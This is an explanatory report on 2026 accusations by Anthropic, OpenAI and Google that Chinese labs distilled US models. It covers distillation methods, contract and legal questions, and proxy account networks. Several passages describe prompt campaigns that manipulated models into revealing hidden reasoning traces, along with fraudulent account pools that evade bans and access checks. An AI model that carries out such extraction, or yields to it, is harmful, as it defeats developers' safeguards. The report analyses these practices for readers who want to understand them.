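# US AI developers' disclosures of large-scale distillation by Chinese labs

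## What it means to distil a model through its API

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In 2025 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other US developers reported that Chinese AI labs had distilled American models on a large scale to build competing models.

The models at issue are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models are closed, meaning the companies keep the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, on their own servers. Customers reach the models through a chat website or through an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. A request and its answer together are called an exchange. A distiller using an API has no access to the model's weights and can collect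 only the text it returns.

That text is mostly useful in post-training, the stage after a language model has learned from a huge body of general text. Post-training shapes the model's reasoning, behaviour and use of tools such as a code runner. Good examples for this stage are expensive to get from people, but a strong model can write them cheaply.

### Probabilities and text

The classical method needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, as well as the text it produces. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large image and speech recognisers into small ones, and they noticed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers carry information. Given a photograph of a BMW, a network assigns a small probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between them reflects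 how the network generalises. So they trained the small network to reproduce the large one's whole list of probabilities, after flattening the list with a setting called temperature so that the small values counted for more. On a test of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 errors, and this training reduced a small network's errors from 146 to 74. A small network trained this way on examples that included no 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, after the researchers corrected a single bias term.

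For a language model, the list of probabilities covers every token that could come next. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, $p_T$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p_\theta$ for the student's, where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. The classical loss (the quantity that training pushes down) is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence between the two distributions, added up over positions:

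$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\theta)=\sum_t \sum_v p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p_T(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The loss is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's exactly. Computing the loss requires the teacher's full distribution at each position. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that it also requires a shared tokenizer, the scheme that cuts text into tokens. The strongest closed models usually provide neither.

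What an API does return is a sample, one token per position drawn from that distribution. Training on samples uses the next-token cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The formula no longer includes the teacher's probabilities. The loss is large wherever the student gives a low probability to the token the teacher wrote. A probability of 0.05 adds 3.0 to the total, while 0.6 adds about 0.5. Practitioners call this method supervised fine-tuning.

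The two losses are closely related. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) derives the second from the first by putting all of the teacher's probability on the sampled token. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin et al., 2026) describes fine-tuning on teacher text as a Monte Carlo approximation to KL matching, meaning an estimate from random draws. Suppose that at some point in a program the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Classical distillation gives the student both numbers, while text-only distillation gives it one sampled token, so the student can learn the 70–30 split only from many answers that go through similar points. A distiller without the probabilities therefore needs more answers to make up for them.

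### From one prompt to a training record

Suppose a distiller wants a student model that writes better Python. A script works through a long list of tasks, one of which is to write a function that merges overlapping date ranges. The script sends the task to the API with an account key and the name of the model. The developer's servers run the model, charge the account by the token and return the function, perhaps with a paragraph of explanation. The script saves the task and the answer as a pair. Ordinary programmers' software sends much the same kind of request throughout the day.

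The rest happens on the distiller's own machines, where the developer cannot see it. Because code can be checked automatically, the distiller runs the function against tests and discards it if it fails. Van Duijn and colleagues treat such curation as a standard stage between generating data and training on it. If the function passes, the distiller saves it with its task as a short conversation, in which the task is the user's message and the function is the assistant's reply. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) used this format to train student models on 4,000 teacher responses. The training software then masks the prompt so that only the answer's tokens count towards the loss. *SODA* (2026) includes this step in its account of distilling from closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude.

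On a longer task, such as fixing a bug in a large codebase, the model reads files, runs commands and reacts to the results over many exchanges. The distiller wants to record the whole sequence, because the student model has to learn what to do after a command fails as well as what a finished fix looks like.

### The teacher as grader

A student model fine-tuned on a teacher's text learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it must continue its own, including any mistakes, and over a long task the mistakes compound. One way to avoid this is to have the student write the answers and the teacher grade them. The grades then serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.

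Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out a version for text-only access. For each prompt the student writes eight answers and the teacher four. The teacher model compares the two sets and writes a rubric of four to twelve criteria, each with a weight $w_k$. In a separate step it checks every student answer against every criterion, without knowing where the answer came from, and records $v_{i,k}=1$ if answer $i$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

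$$r_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,v_{i,k}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

In one of their problems, the student must decide whether $n^3+3n^2+2n+1$ can be divisible by 2024. It cannot, because the first three terms sum to $n(n+1)(n+2)$, which is always even, so the whole expression is odd. One student answer factorised correctly but missed the general parity argument, and earned 17 of 22 points on the grading criteria, for a reward of 0.77. Another invented a derivation, guessed 337 and earned 5 points, for a reward of 0.23. The training algorithm compares rewards within the group of answers and shifts the student towards the better ones.

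In a matched test on four sets of competition mathematics, the untrained student averaged 15.6% and the teacher 56.5%. The teacher was an open model, so its probabilities were available for comparison. Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers brought the student to 17.3%. Using the teacher's probabilities to score the student's own answers brought it to 32.8%, and text-only grading brought it to 45.9%. So the missing probabilities may be less of an obstacle than the formulas suggest. However, these results cover one small student in one subject and come from the method's inventors. Grading also requires the distiller to call the teacher at every step of training instead of collecting a dataset once.

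In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained the student with rewards from a separate network that learned to tell the student's text from the teacher's. Their 14-billion-parameter student scored comparably to GPT-5-Chat on an automatic evaluation of chat answers, which are much easier to match than a frontier model's work on long tasks. A teacher can also supply training tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) mentions distillers who want tens of thousands of distinct tasks for their own reinforcement learning.

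### Why hidden reasoning matters

Many current models write a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which they work through the problem, before the final answer. For the date-range task, the model might note that the input could be unsorted, try one approach, find that it fails on ranges that only touch, and settle on another. None of this reasoning appears in the finished function. In a training record, the trace goes before the answer as more tokens to predict, and these tokens show how to reach an answer and how to recover from a failed approach.

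*Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) found that, averaged over several benchmarks, training on exposed traces was better than training on answers alone by a factor of 2.09, and better than training on summaries by a factor of 1.25. The smaller gain over summaries suggests that even a summary reveals a good deal. Long traces do not suit every student model, however. Van Duijn and colleagues review work in which small models learned more from the shorter reasoning of a weaker teacher.

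Developers therefore have reason to withhold reasoning traces. According to Anthropic's API documentation, any reasoning text customers can read is a summary, and the API returns the full version only in encrypted form. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, suspects that fear of distillation also led Google to stop showing its Gemini models' reasoning traces.

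### What developers permit and forbid

Most distillation is unremarkable. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate method that frontier labs routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distilling other people's models is common too. Lambert reports in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models derive largely from Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that Ai2's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed ones. At the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI, Musk conceded that his company xAI had partly distilled OpenAI's technology.

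The contract for a closed model sets out what a customer may do. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid users to develop competing products, a ban that covers training AI models. They also forbid scraping and require accurate account information. Anthropic's *Commercial terms*, which govern API keys, require customers to comply with a usage policy and a list of supported regions. A clause in the same terms, reproduced by the tracking site ConductAtlas, forbids training competing models or reselling access without Anthropic's approval. OpenAI's services agreement likewise forbids customers to use output to develop competing models, "except for a Permitted Exception". An earlier version, OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), allowed, for example, models meant mainly to classify or organise data. A company may thus use GPT answers to train a filter that sorts its customers' emails,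 but not to train a rival chatbot.

Anthropic's consumer terms also assign to the user any rights the company has in the outputs, if the user follows the terms. The restriction on training is the customer's promise about how to use text that the customer otherwise owns. For years developers seldom enforced that promise. Interconnects counts one prominent case of a developer restricting a company's accounts before the recent Chinese cases.

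Location also limits access. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China, and RTÉ reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's products were also unavailable there, although some users reached US chatbots through virtual private networks. Chinese companies could still sign up through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) closed that route to any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the entity operates. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or help the intelligence services, and also cited distillation as a concern. The rule could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, among others, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

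Since then, any use of Claude by a Chinese-owned lab has broken Anthropic's rules, whatever the lab does with the answers. To show a breach of this regional rule, a developer needs to know who is behind an account, while showing a breach of the training rule requires knowing what happened to the text after it left the API.

### Whether it is theft, and whether it is an attack

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that the law does not support describing models as stolen, as US officials and companies often do. Training a competing model on another model's answers usually breaches the terms of service, even if the customer registered honestly and paid in full. But a breach of contract is not in itself a crime, and counting every breach of terms as theft would leave the word with no limit.

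Deceptive registration is legally more serious than breaking a website's terms. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, punishes access without authorisation. Since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough to violate the Act. A lab is in a weaker legal position if it returns under false names or someone else's credentials after a developer has cut it off. Sokhansanj points to *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to get protected records.

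Distillation would be theft in the legal sense only if the distiller took some property. The weights and source code stay where they are. Copyright does not protect machine output without sufficient human authorship, and trade-secret law requires reasonable efforts at secrecy, which are hard to show for answers available to anyone with an account. Sokhansanj allows that full non-public reasoning traces would change the case, but in July 2026 saw no evidence that distillers could get them. That assessment now looks less secure, because Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking* states that a user could get Claude to print reasoning that the API returns only in encrypted form. The page, which covers restrictions that start with accounts opened from 31 August 2026, links the practice to illicit distillation. If distillers did obtain traces in this way, a trade-secret claim would be stronger.

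Writing in Interconnects, Lambert makes two objections to the phrase "distillation attack". The first is that distillation in the 2015 sense cannot be done through an API that hides the probabilities, so he prefers to speak of synthetic data. This objection is now mostly historical, since researchers routinely use "distillation" for training on text. His stronger objection is that the reported conduct differs from everyday practice because it involves false identity and attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which he would call "jailbreaking or abuse". Anthropic answers that the pattern of use makes it an attack, with hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of similar prompts, all aimed at one narrow capability.

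Both sides have a stake, since Anthropic sells the model that others are copying from and Lambert's institute trains its models partly on the output of closed ones. Lambert worries that lawmakers who take the label at face value will write rules against distillation itself, which would restrict American academics and small companies while the Chinese labs kept distilling.

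## Who disclosed what, and whom they named

OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon after DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in early 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 OpenAI put its accusations in a memo to the US House Select Committee on China. Google published a report on attempts to copy its Gemini models the same day. Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs by name. More accusations followed in June and September.

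### OpenAI's memo to Congress

In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US labs, Reuters reported (Seetharaman and Arámburo, 2026, *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*). OpenAI said it had observed accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" getting around its access restrictions, partly by sending requests through third-party routers that hid their origin. The News, a Pakistani paper that ran the Reuters story, also quotes OpenAI as writing, "We also know that DeepSeek employees developed code" to collect the outputs of US models automatically for distillation.

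OpenAI claimed to know only that DeepSeek employees wrote the code. That claim doesn't cover how much text the code collected or what DeepSeek then did with it, and the quoted passages give no count of accounts or requests. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI also told the committee, without naming anyone else, that Chinese model providers and university labs were using its models in ways that would be "highly beneficial" to someone building a competitor by distillation.

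Accounts differ on whether the memo was public. Reuters and Bloomberg wrote that they had seen or reviewed it, which usually means that someone passed it to them. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, states that OpenAI released it publicly. Both could be true if the release came after the first stories. By April the memo was circulating under its full title, which ends "on Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". It was a policy submission, and OpenAI was asking legislators to see distillation as part of a contest with China.

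### Google's report on Gemini

Google made its disclosure in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's quarterly public report on how hackers use AI. Google prefers the term "model extraction", which it defines as using legitimate access to question a model systematically and training a new model on its answers. Anthropic later defined illicit distillation as a covert, industrial-scale campaign, typically enabled by fraud, so an honestly registered customer who trained a rival model on the answers would fall under Google's definition but probably not under Anthropic's. Google called the practice a form of intellectual property theft, the label that Sokhansanj disputes, though Google Cloud itself offers tools for distillation.

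In the report's one worked case, Google identified more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini write out its full reasoning instead of the usual summary. One instruction required that the language of the "thinking content" be "strictly consistent with the main language of the user input". Given a question in Korean, a model might otherwise reason in English and translate only its conclusion. Under this instruction it should reason in Korean as well, and if the full trace appears in the reply, the distiller has an example of Korean reasoning to train on. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English across a wide variety of tasks.

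The inference is reasonable, but the published details do not prove it. A company running a general assistant for Korean customers would also send broad questions, and might also want reasoning that its customers or staff could read. Google presumably saw more in the traffic than it published. It did not say how many accounts were involved or over what period the prompts arrived. Google wrote that its systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", but did not say how much reasoning was extracted.

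Google named no Chinese lab. It blamed "private sector entities all over the world" and researchers, and did not say which country the 100,000 prompts came from. It was willing to implicate China elsewhere in the same report, where it ties several hacking groups to the Chinese state and describes what each did with Gemini. Google has not explained the difference. Its evidence about the prompts may not have pointed to anyone in particular, or it may have seen a commercial or legal risk in naming a company. The report's next edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 11 May, describes China-linked hackers who pool accounts at several AI providers, but reports no new distillation campaign and accuses no Chinese AI lab.

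People have nonetheless cited Google as an accuser. In written testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood, who had co-written a study for the America First Policy Institute, said that all major US AI companies, "including Google, Anthropic, and xAI", had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. His footnote first cites Google's February report, which does not support the claim about Google. The sentence gives no details of an accusation by xAI.

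### Anthropic names the labs

Anthropic was far more direct. In the first sentence of its 23 February post, it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of industrial-scale campaigns to extract Claude's capabilities. It said the campaigns totalled over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. For each lab, it gave a separate count of exchanges and listed the capabilities targeted, and it attributed each campaign "with high confidence". It also said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched request data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but it named no individuals.

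The post also argues for US export controls on advanced chips, which the fast progress of Chinese labs has made harder to defend. Anthropic argued that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them at scale requires advanced chips. The count of exchanges cannot establish the first claim, because it doesn't show how good the student models would have been without Claude's answers. Anthropic offered no measurement of that.

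Executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have also told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they detected distillation originating in China on their platforms, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. ASIS does not name the companies involved.

### The accusations of June and September

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, the Chinese technology and e-commerce group, which it had not named in February. Reuters saw the letter, and Chen and Zhang (2026) relayed its account in China's Global Times on 25 June, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. According to that account, Anthropic described the largest known distillation attack against it and blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, put the volume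 at 28 million responses. Lawfare quotes Anthropic as urging the US in the letter to "penalize bad behavior" by Chinese labs and pointing out that Alibaba is listed on the New York Stock Exchange and answers to American investors and regulators.

The longest list of accused labs came in September, in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). This is a threat-intelligence report, and the chapter on distillation shares it with Russian espionage and a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic gave the accused labs code numbers, as it did the hackers. It renewed its charges against Alibaba and the three labs from February, and added three more:

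- Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai outside China and makes the GLM models
- Xiaomi, which makes the MiMo models
- SenseTime

Some of the accusations were of a new kind. Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and keeping the exchanges for training. It also described an attack by Zhipu on the top model of "another leading US frontier lab", which it did not name.

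Anthropic published the number of exchanges for five of the seven labs, from over 400,000 for Xiaomi to over 151 million for Alibaba. The Alibaba figure covers May to July and is more than five times the figure in the June letter. A later cut-off or a fuller investigation could explain the gap, but Anthropic did not mention the earlier figure.

The total of seven labs is loose because it includes SenseTime and MiniMax, which have no volume beside their names and face different kinds of accusation. Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and of using Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. Buying logged conversations is hard to fit under Anthropic's own definition, which describes a covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities. Anthropic also described a shell company that resells access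 only to Anthropic and OpenAI models, and said this "suggests" MiniMax set it up to harvest exchanges. In February, it had already accused MiniMax of conducting over 13 million exchanges itself.

US agencies issued their own list on 8 September (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*, 2026). It names six firms, including five of the seven that Anthropic named, all but Xiaomi and SenseTime. The sixth is StepFun, another Chinese developer (Caixin Global, 2026).

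On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which described an effort, starting in the first week of July, to extract "protected reasoning", its term for its models' hidden traces. The operators manipulated exchanges with the model so that it reproduced the hidden text, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI held individuals associated with Moonshot responsible for parts of the campaign but offered no hard evidence for the link. OpenAI had accused a different party in February. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts.

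In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, none of which depends on a US developer's logs.

| Date (2026) | Author | Form | Audience | Accused party | Headline claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | OpenAI | Letter | House Select Committee on China | DeepSeek and its employees; unnamed Chinese providers and university labs | DeepSeek is trying to "free-ride" on US labs |
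| 12 February | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Quarterly threat report | Public, especially firms that run their own models | Companies and researchers worldwide; no lab by name | Over 100,000 prompts sought Gemini's reasoning |
| 23 February | Anthropic | Company post | Public | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax | Over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts |
| June | Anthropic | Letter | US lawmakers | Operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab | About 28 million responses, the largest known attack on Anthropic |
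| September | Anthropic | Threat report | Public | Alibaba, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax | Campaigns by seven labs, with Alibaba's the largest |
| 30 September | OpenAI | Company post | Public | Individuals associated with Moonshot AI, for parts of the campaign | A coordinated effort to extract hidden reasoning |

### How strongly each developer accuses

Anthropic accuses organisations, writing in February that "These labs generated over 16 million exchanges", which rules out an employee acting alone. OpenAI is more inclined to accuse people. It accused DeepSeek employees in the memo and individuals associated with Moonshot in the later post. The distinction has some practical importance because an engineer at a Chinese lab might use ChatGPT through a foreign account to debug code, breaking OpenAI's rules but on nobody's orders. Thousands of accounts extracting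 hidden reasoning are much harder to explain as the work of individuals acting on their own. Still, OpenAI does not claim in its reported wording that Moonshot's management directed the work, and that wording covers only part of the activity.

In its September account, Anthropic first refers to "operators affiliated with Alibaba", the phrase from the June letter. A few lines later, it attributes the activity to Alibaba itself, calling the pipeline "Alibaba's" and describing how Alibaba shifts its traffic when Anthropic bans a set of accounts. Anthropic did not define "affiliated", which could cover staff, contractors or a subsidiary.

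Anthropic then claimed that the transcripts helped to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which is perhaps the boldest claim in any of these documents. A count of requests cannot show what happened in training, and Anthropic stated the claim as fact without giving its basis. One plausible basis is Alibaba's use of Claude to help build its internal systems for developing models, which Anthropic also reported. Those exchanges may have revealed what the transcripts were for.

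Intelligence agencies use "high confidence" for judgements that rest on good evidence, not to claim certainty. Anthropic applies the phrase to its judgements about which lab was behind the traffic. It often hedges about the labs' purposes. It wrote that Zhipu "likely" used Claude's outputs throughout its training pipeline, and that Xiaomi "may have" launched a free trial of a model to gather developers' conversations and replay them through Claude. Anthropic deserves credit for these hedges, but people who quote only the list of names leave them out.

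OpenAI also hedged about the purpose of the July activity. It called the activity "consistent with adversarial distillation", which means distillation would explain what it saw, but something else might too. It separately discussed who was responsible, under a heading that calls this an "assessment". This language is more guarded than February's "we also know", which may be because OpenAI was writing to a friendly committee in February and publishing a post that Moonshot's lawyers could read in July. It may equally be because the evidence was different.

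The developers counted different things. Google counted prompts it had identified in one campaign. Anthropic counts exchanges and assigns them to labs, over periods of ten days to three months in the September report. OpenAI's figure is for extraction requests, apparently a narrow class of request aimed at hidden reasoning. The gap between 16,000 and 151 million therefore probably reflects differences in what each company chose to count as much as differences in the size of the campaigns.

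Journalists and advocates tended to strengthen the claims when they repeated them. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, wrote that OpenAI alleged wide-scale distillation by Moonshot itself. FDD recast the February memo's "free-ride" as stealing. Even Johnson's careful story has "encryption bypass" in its headline, which a hurried reader could mistake for the broken encryption that OpenAI expressly ruled out. Anyone relying on news reports will tend to overestimate how strong the accusations are, especially OpenAI's.

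DeepSeek and Moonshot are the only labs that more than one developer accused by name in these documents. OpenAI and Anthropic both accused people at DeepSeek in February, and both linked Moonshot to the extraction of hidden reasoning in September. Their agreement is useful evidence because each company was looking at its own traffic. It is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because Anthropic has written that it shares technical indicators with other labs and that industry partners corroborated some of its February attributions. Among the developers, only Anthropic accused Alibaba, MiniMax, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

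## How the account and proxy networks are said to work

A Chinese lab that wants Claude's answers in bulk cannot register under its own name, so it needs accounts that seem to belong to someone else. According to Anthropic, the labs get them from proxy services, which resell access to a model and hide the end user from its developer. These services, known in China as transfer stations, also sell to students, programmers and companies, so an account that carried a lab's requests may also have carried requests from many other customers.

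### From sign-up to ban

The chain begins with the account suppliers. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use stolen API keys, so a stranger's requests run on a real company's account. In February, Anthropic had named education accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations as the most exploited routes, presumably because they offer free or cheap usage.

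Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described the trade in a 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk. Some merchants register accounts in bulk, others sell the phone numbers or payment cards needed to sign up, and almost nobody handles every step. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Qian, relying partly on informal conversations, reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks in person.

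Not all of this involves theft. Qian's list of sources includes free sign-up credit, student discounts, other people's unused quota, and flat-rate subscriptions that a reseller divides among several customers. Accounts bought with stolen cards also enter the pools, but Qian could not establish what share they make up. Anthropic has not defined "fraudulent", and the word may cover anything from a stolen card to a paid subscription shared against the rules. Operators other than labs can also create accounts by the thousand. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) mentions a case at Kilo Code, which makes a coding assistant, where attackers opened thousands of accounts to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or ran other people's traffic through them.

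The proxy service pools the accounts. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how such a service handles a request. The customer holds a key issued by the proxy, not by Anthropic. The proxy checks that key, picks one of its own accounts with the developer, forwards the request under that account's credentials, returns the answer and records the tokens for billing. Legitimate aggregators such as OpenRouter do much the same, though Qian notes that they work under agreements with the developers and charge standard rates.

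Anthropic calls the networks behind these services "hydra clusters". The operator spreads traffic over many fraudulent accounts, some on Anthropic's own API and some on cloud platforms that also sell Claude, so losing one account does little harm. This also lets a customer send more requests at once and makes each account look less busy. Anthropic saw DeepSeek's accounts sending identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, with shared payment methods, and interpreted this as load balancing. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of several types, which Anthropic says made them harder to recognise as one operation.

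When Anthropic bans an account, the operator replaces it. In the clearest example, from the September report, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had been using, and the traffic soon moved to a second pool. Anthropic wrote that Alibaba moved the traffic, but a reseller whose accounts stopped working might well move all its customers to new ones without being asked. Qian estimates that suppliers can set up a replacement proxy within hours.

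OpenAI's February memo gives much less detail on this point. The "obfuscated third-party routers" it mentions, as quoted in The News, would forward traffic as described above, but the quoted passages don't identify any. OpenAI also wrote that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek employees were "developing methods" to get access. That sounds more like engineers building their own tools than a lab buying access from a supplier, though they could have done both. The memo supports Anthropic's claim that people linked to DeepSeek disguised their traffic, but not its description of large commercial account networks.

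### What the account counts mean

Anthropic's February totals, 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts, work out at an average of

$$\frac{16{,}000{,}000}{24{,}000}\approx 667 \text{ exchanges per account.}$$

One programmer could reach the average of several hundred exchanges per account in a few busy days, because a coding agent sends a new request at almost every step of a task. But the average describes a typical account only if the labs spread their traffic evenly, and Anthropic's figures show that they did not. Moonshot sent 3.4 million exchanges through "hundreds" of accounts. That works out to about 3,400 exchanges per account if there were 999 accounts, which is five times the overall average, and over 11,000 if there were 300.

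The traffic could have been even more uneven. If 1,000 accounts had sent 15,000 exchanges each and the other 23,000 had sent about 43 each, the total would still be 16 million and the average 667, but the first group would look automated and the second would look like hobbyists. An operation could also go through 24,000 accounts by running 500 at a time and losing all of them every week for 48 weeks. Anthropic did not disclose how traffic was distributed across accounts or when the three campaigns took place, so outsiders cannot tell how many accounts were active at once.

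The only figure for simultaneous use comes from Anthropic, which wrote that a single proxy network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. It did not say which lab was buying from the network, or whether those 20,000 are among the 24,000 accounts in the February disclosure. If they are, one reseller supplied over four fifths of the accounts in that disclosure, and its other customers were also using them.

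The September report contains enough detail to work out daily rates for four labs:

| Lab and activity | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, cleaning extracted reasoning | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, replaying its users' sessions | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
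| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

Zhipu's rate per account is uncertain because Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to the lab in the same ten days. If all of them came from the 273 accounts, each account averaged about 1,100 a day.

On its busiest day, Alibaba's pool carried roughly 150 times as much traffic per account as Moonshot's network. At Alibaba's rate, Moonshot could have relayed its customers' requests through about 35 accounts instead of 5,380. The larger number was probably just the size of the network it was using, with the operator spreading every customer's requests thinly to avoid notice. If so, the number of accounts mostly reflects how the reseller runs its business and is a poor guide to how much a lab took. OpenAI's September figures of 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts average only four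 per account, though the accounts may have sent many other requests that OpenAI left out of that total.

### Who buys from the resellers

Transfer stations advertise on GitHub, Taobao, Twitter and Telegram, and customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Qian puts the usual price at one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, 70–90% below the official rate. Buyers include professors and students, individual programmers, hobbyists, companies that route internal work through the proxy, and smaller resellers who buy wholesale. Qian's profiles of these users come from informal conversations, so they show the variety of customers but not how common each type is.

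Published code provides harder evidence about one group of users, academic researchers. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched the public code behind papers from two 2024 conferences. Of 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 sent requests to at least one unofficial reseller. By searching GitHub for the resellers' web addresses, they eventually found 17 resellers in the code of 187 papers, 116 of which appeared at peer-reviewed venues. The papers' authors mostly worked in places such as China, where access to some closed models is restricted. They left the resellers' addresses in their published code, which suggests they didn't see them as something to hide.

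Individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 resale services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Eleven used free open-source software to handle keys, resale and routing, mostly OneAPI and its offshoot NewAPI. Four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. Someone who can get accounts can fairly easily start a small reselling business with free software and no registration.

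Criminals buy access as well. Most of the accounts behind the fake dating apps in Anthropic's September report were affiliated with proxy networks of Chinese origin.

Qian argues that US officials and Anthropic have misread this market. On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused mainly Chinese actors of "leveraging tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection", in a memo quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. Qian objects that this account treats proxies as something a few labs designed for extraction, when the labs are just a few of the customers in a much larger trade. The criticism seems right about the memo, whose number may repeat the one Anthropic gave two months before. It is less fair to Anthropic, which wrote that labs use commercial services and that one of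 these services had unrelated customers. But Anthropic opened its post by saying that the labs generated their exchanges "through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts", and a reader who stops there will assume the accounts belonged to the labs.

Customers do not always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services on eight models each, comparing the replies with the known habits of many models. In 11 of the 24 cases the replies matched a different model from the one on sale. Two services that sold GPT-5 returned text resembling GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. In a trial where Zhang and colleagues controlled which model answered, the method was right 96% of the time. (Qian writes that the researchers audited all 17 services, which overstates the testing.)

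None of those 24 tests involved Claude. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested resellers of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Answers differed from the official ones at seven of ten cheap services and at two of ten that charged the official price or more. These differences may come from altered settings or instructions, so they do not prove that a reseller swapped the model. The study left out services without an English interface, which excludes much of the Chinese market.

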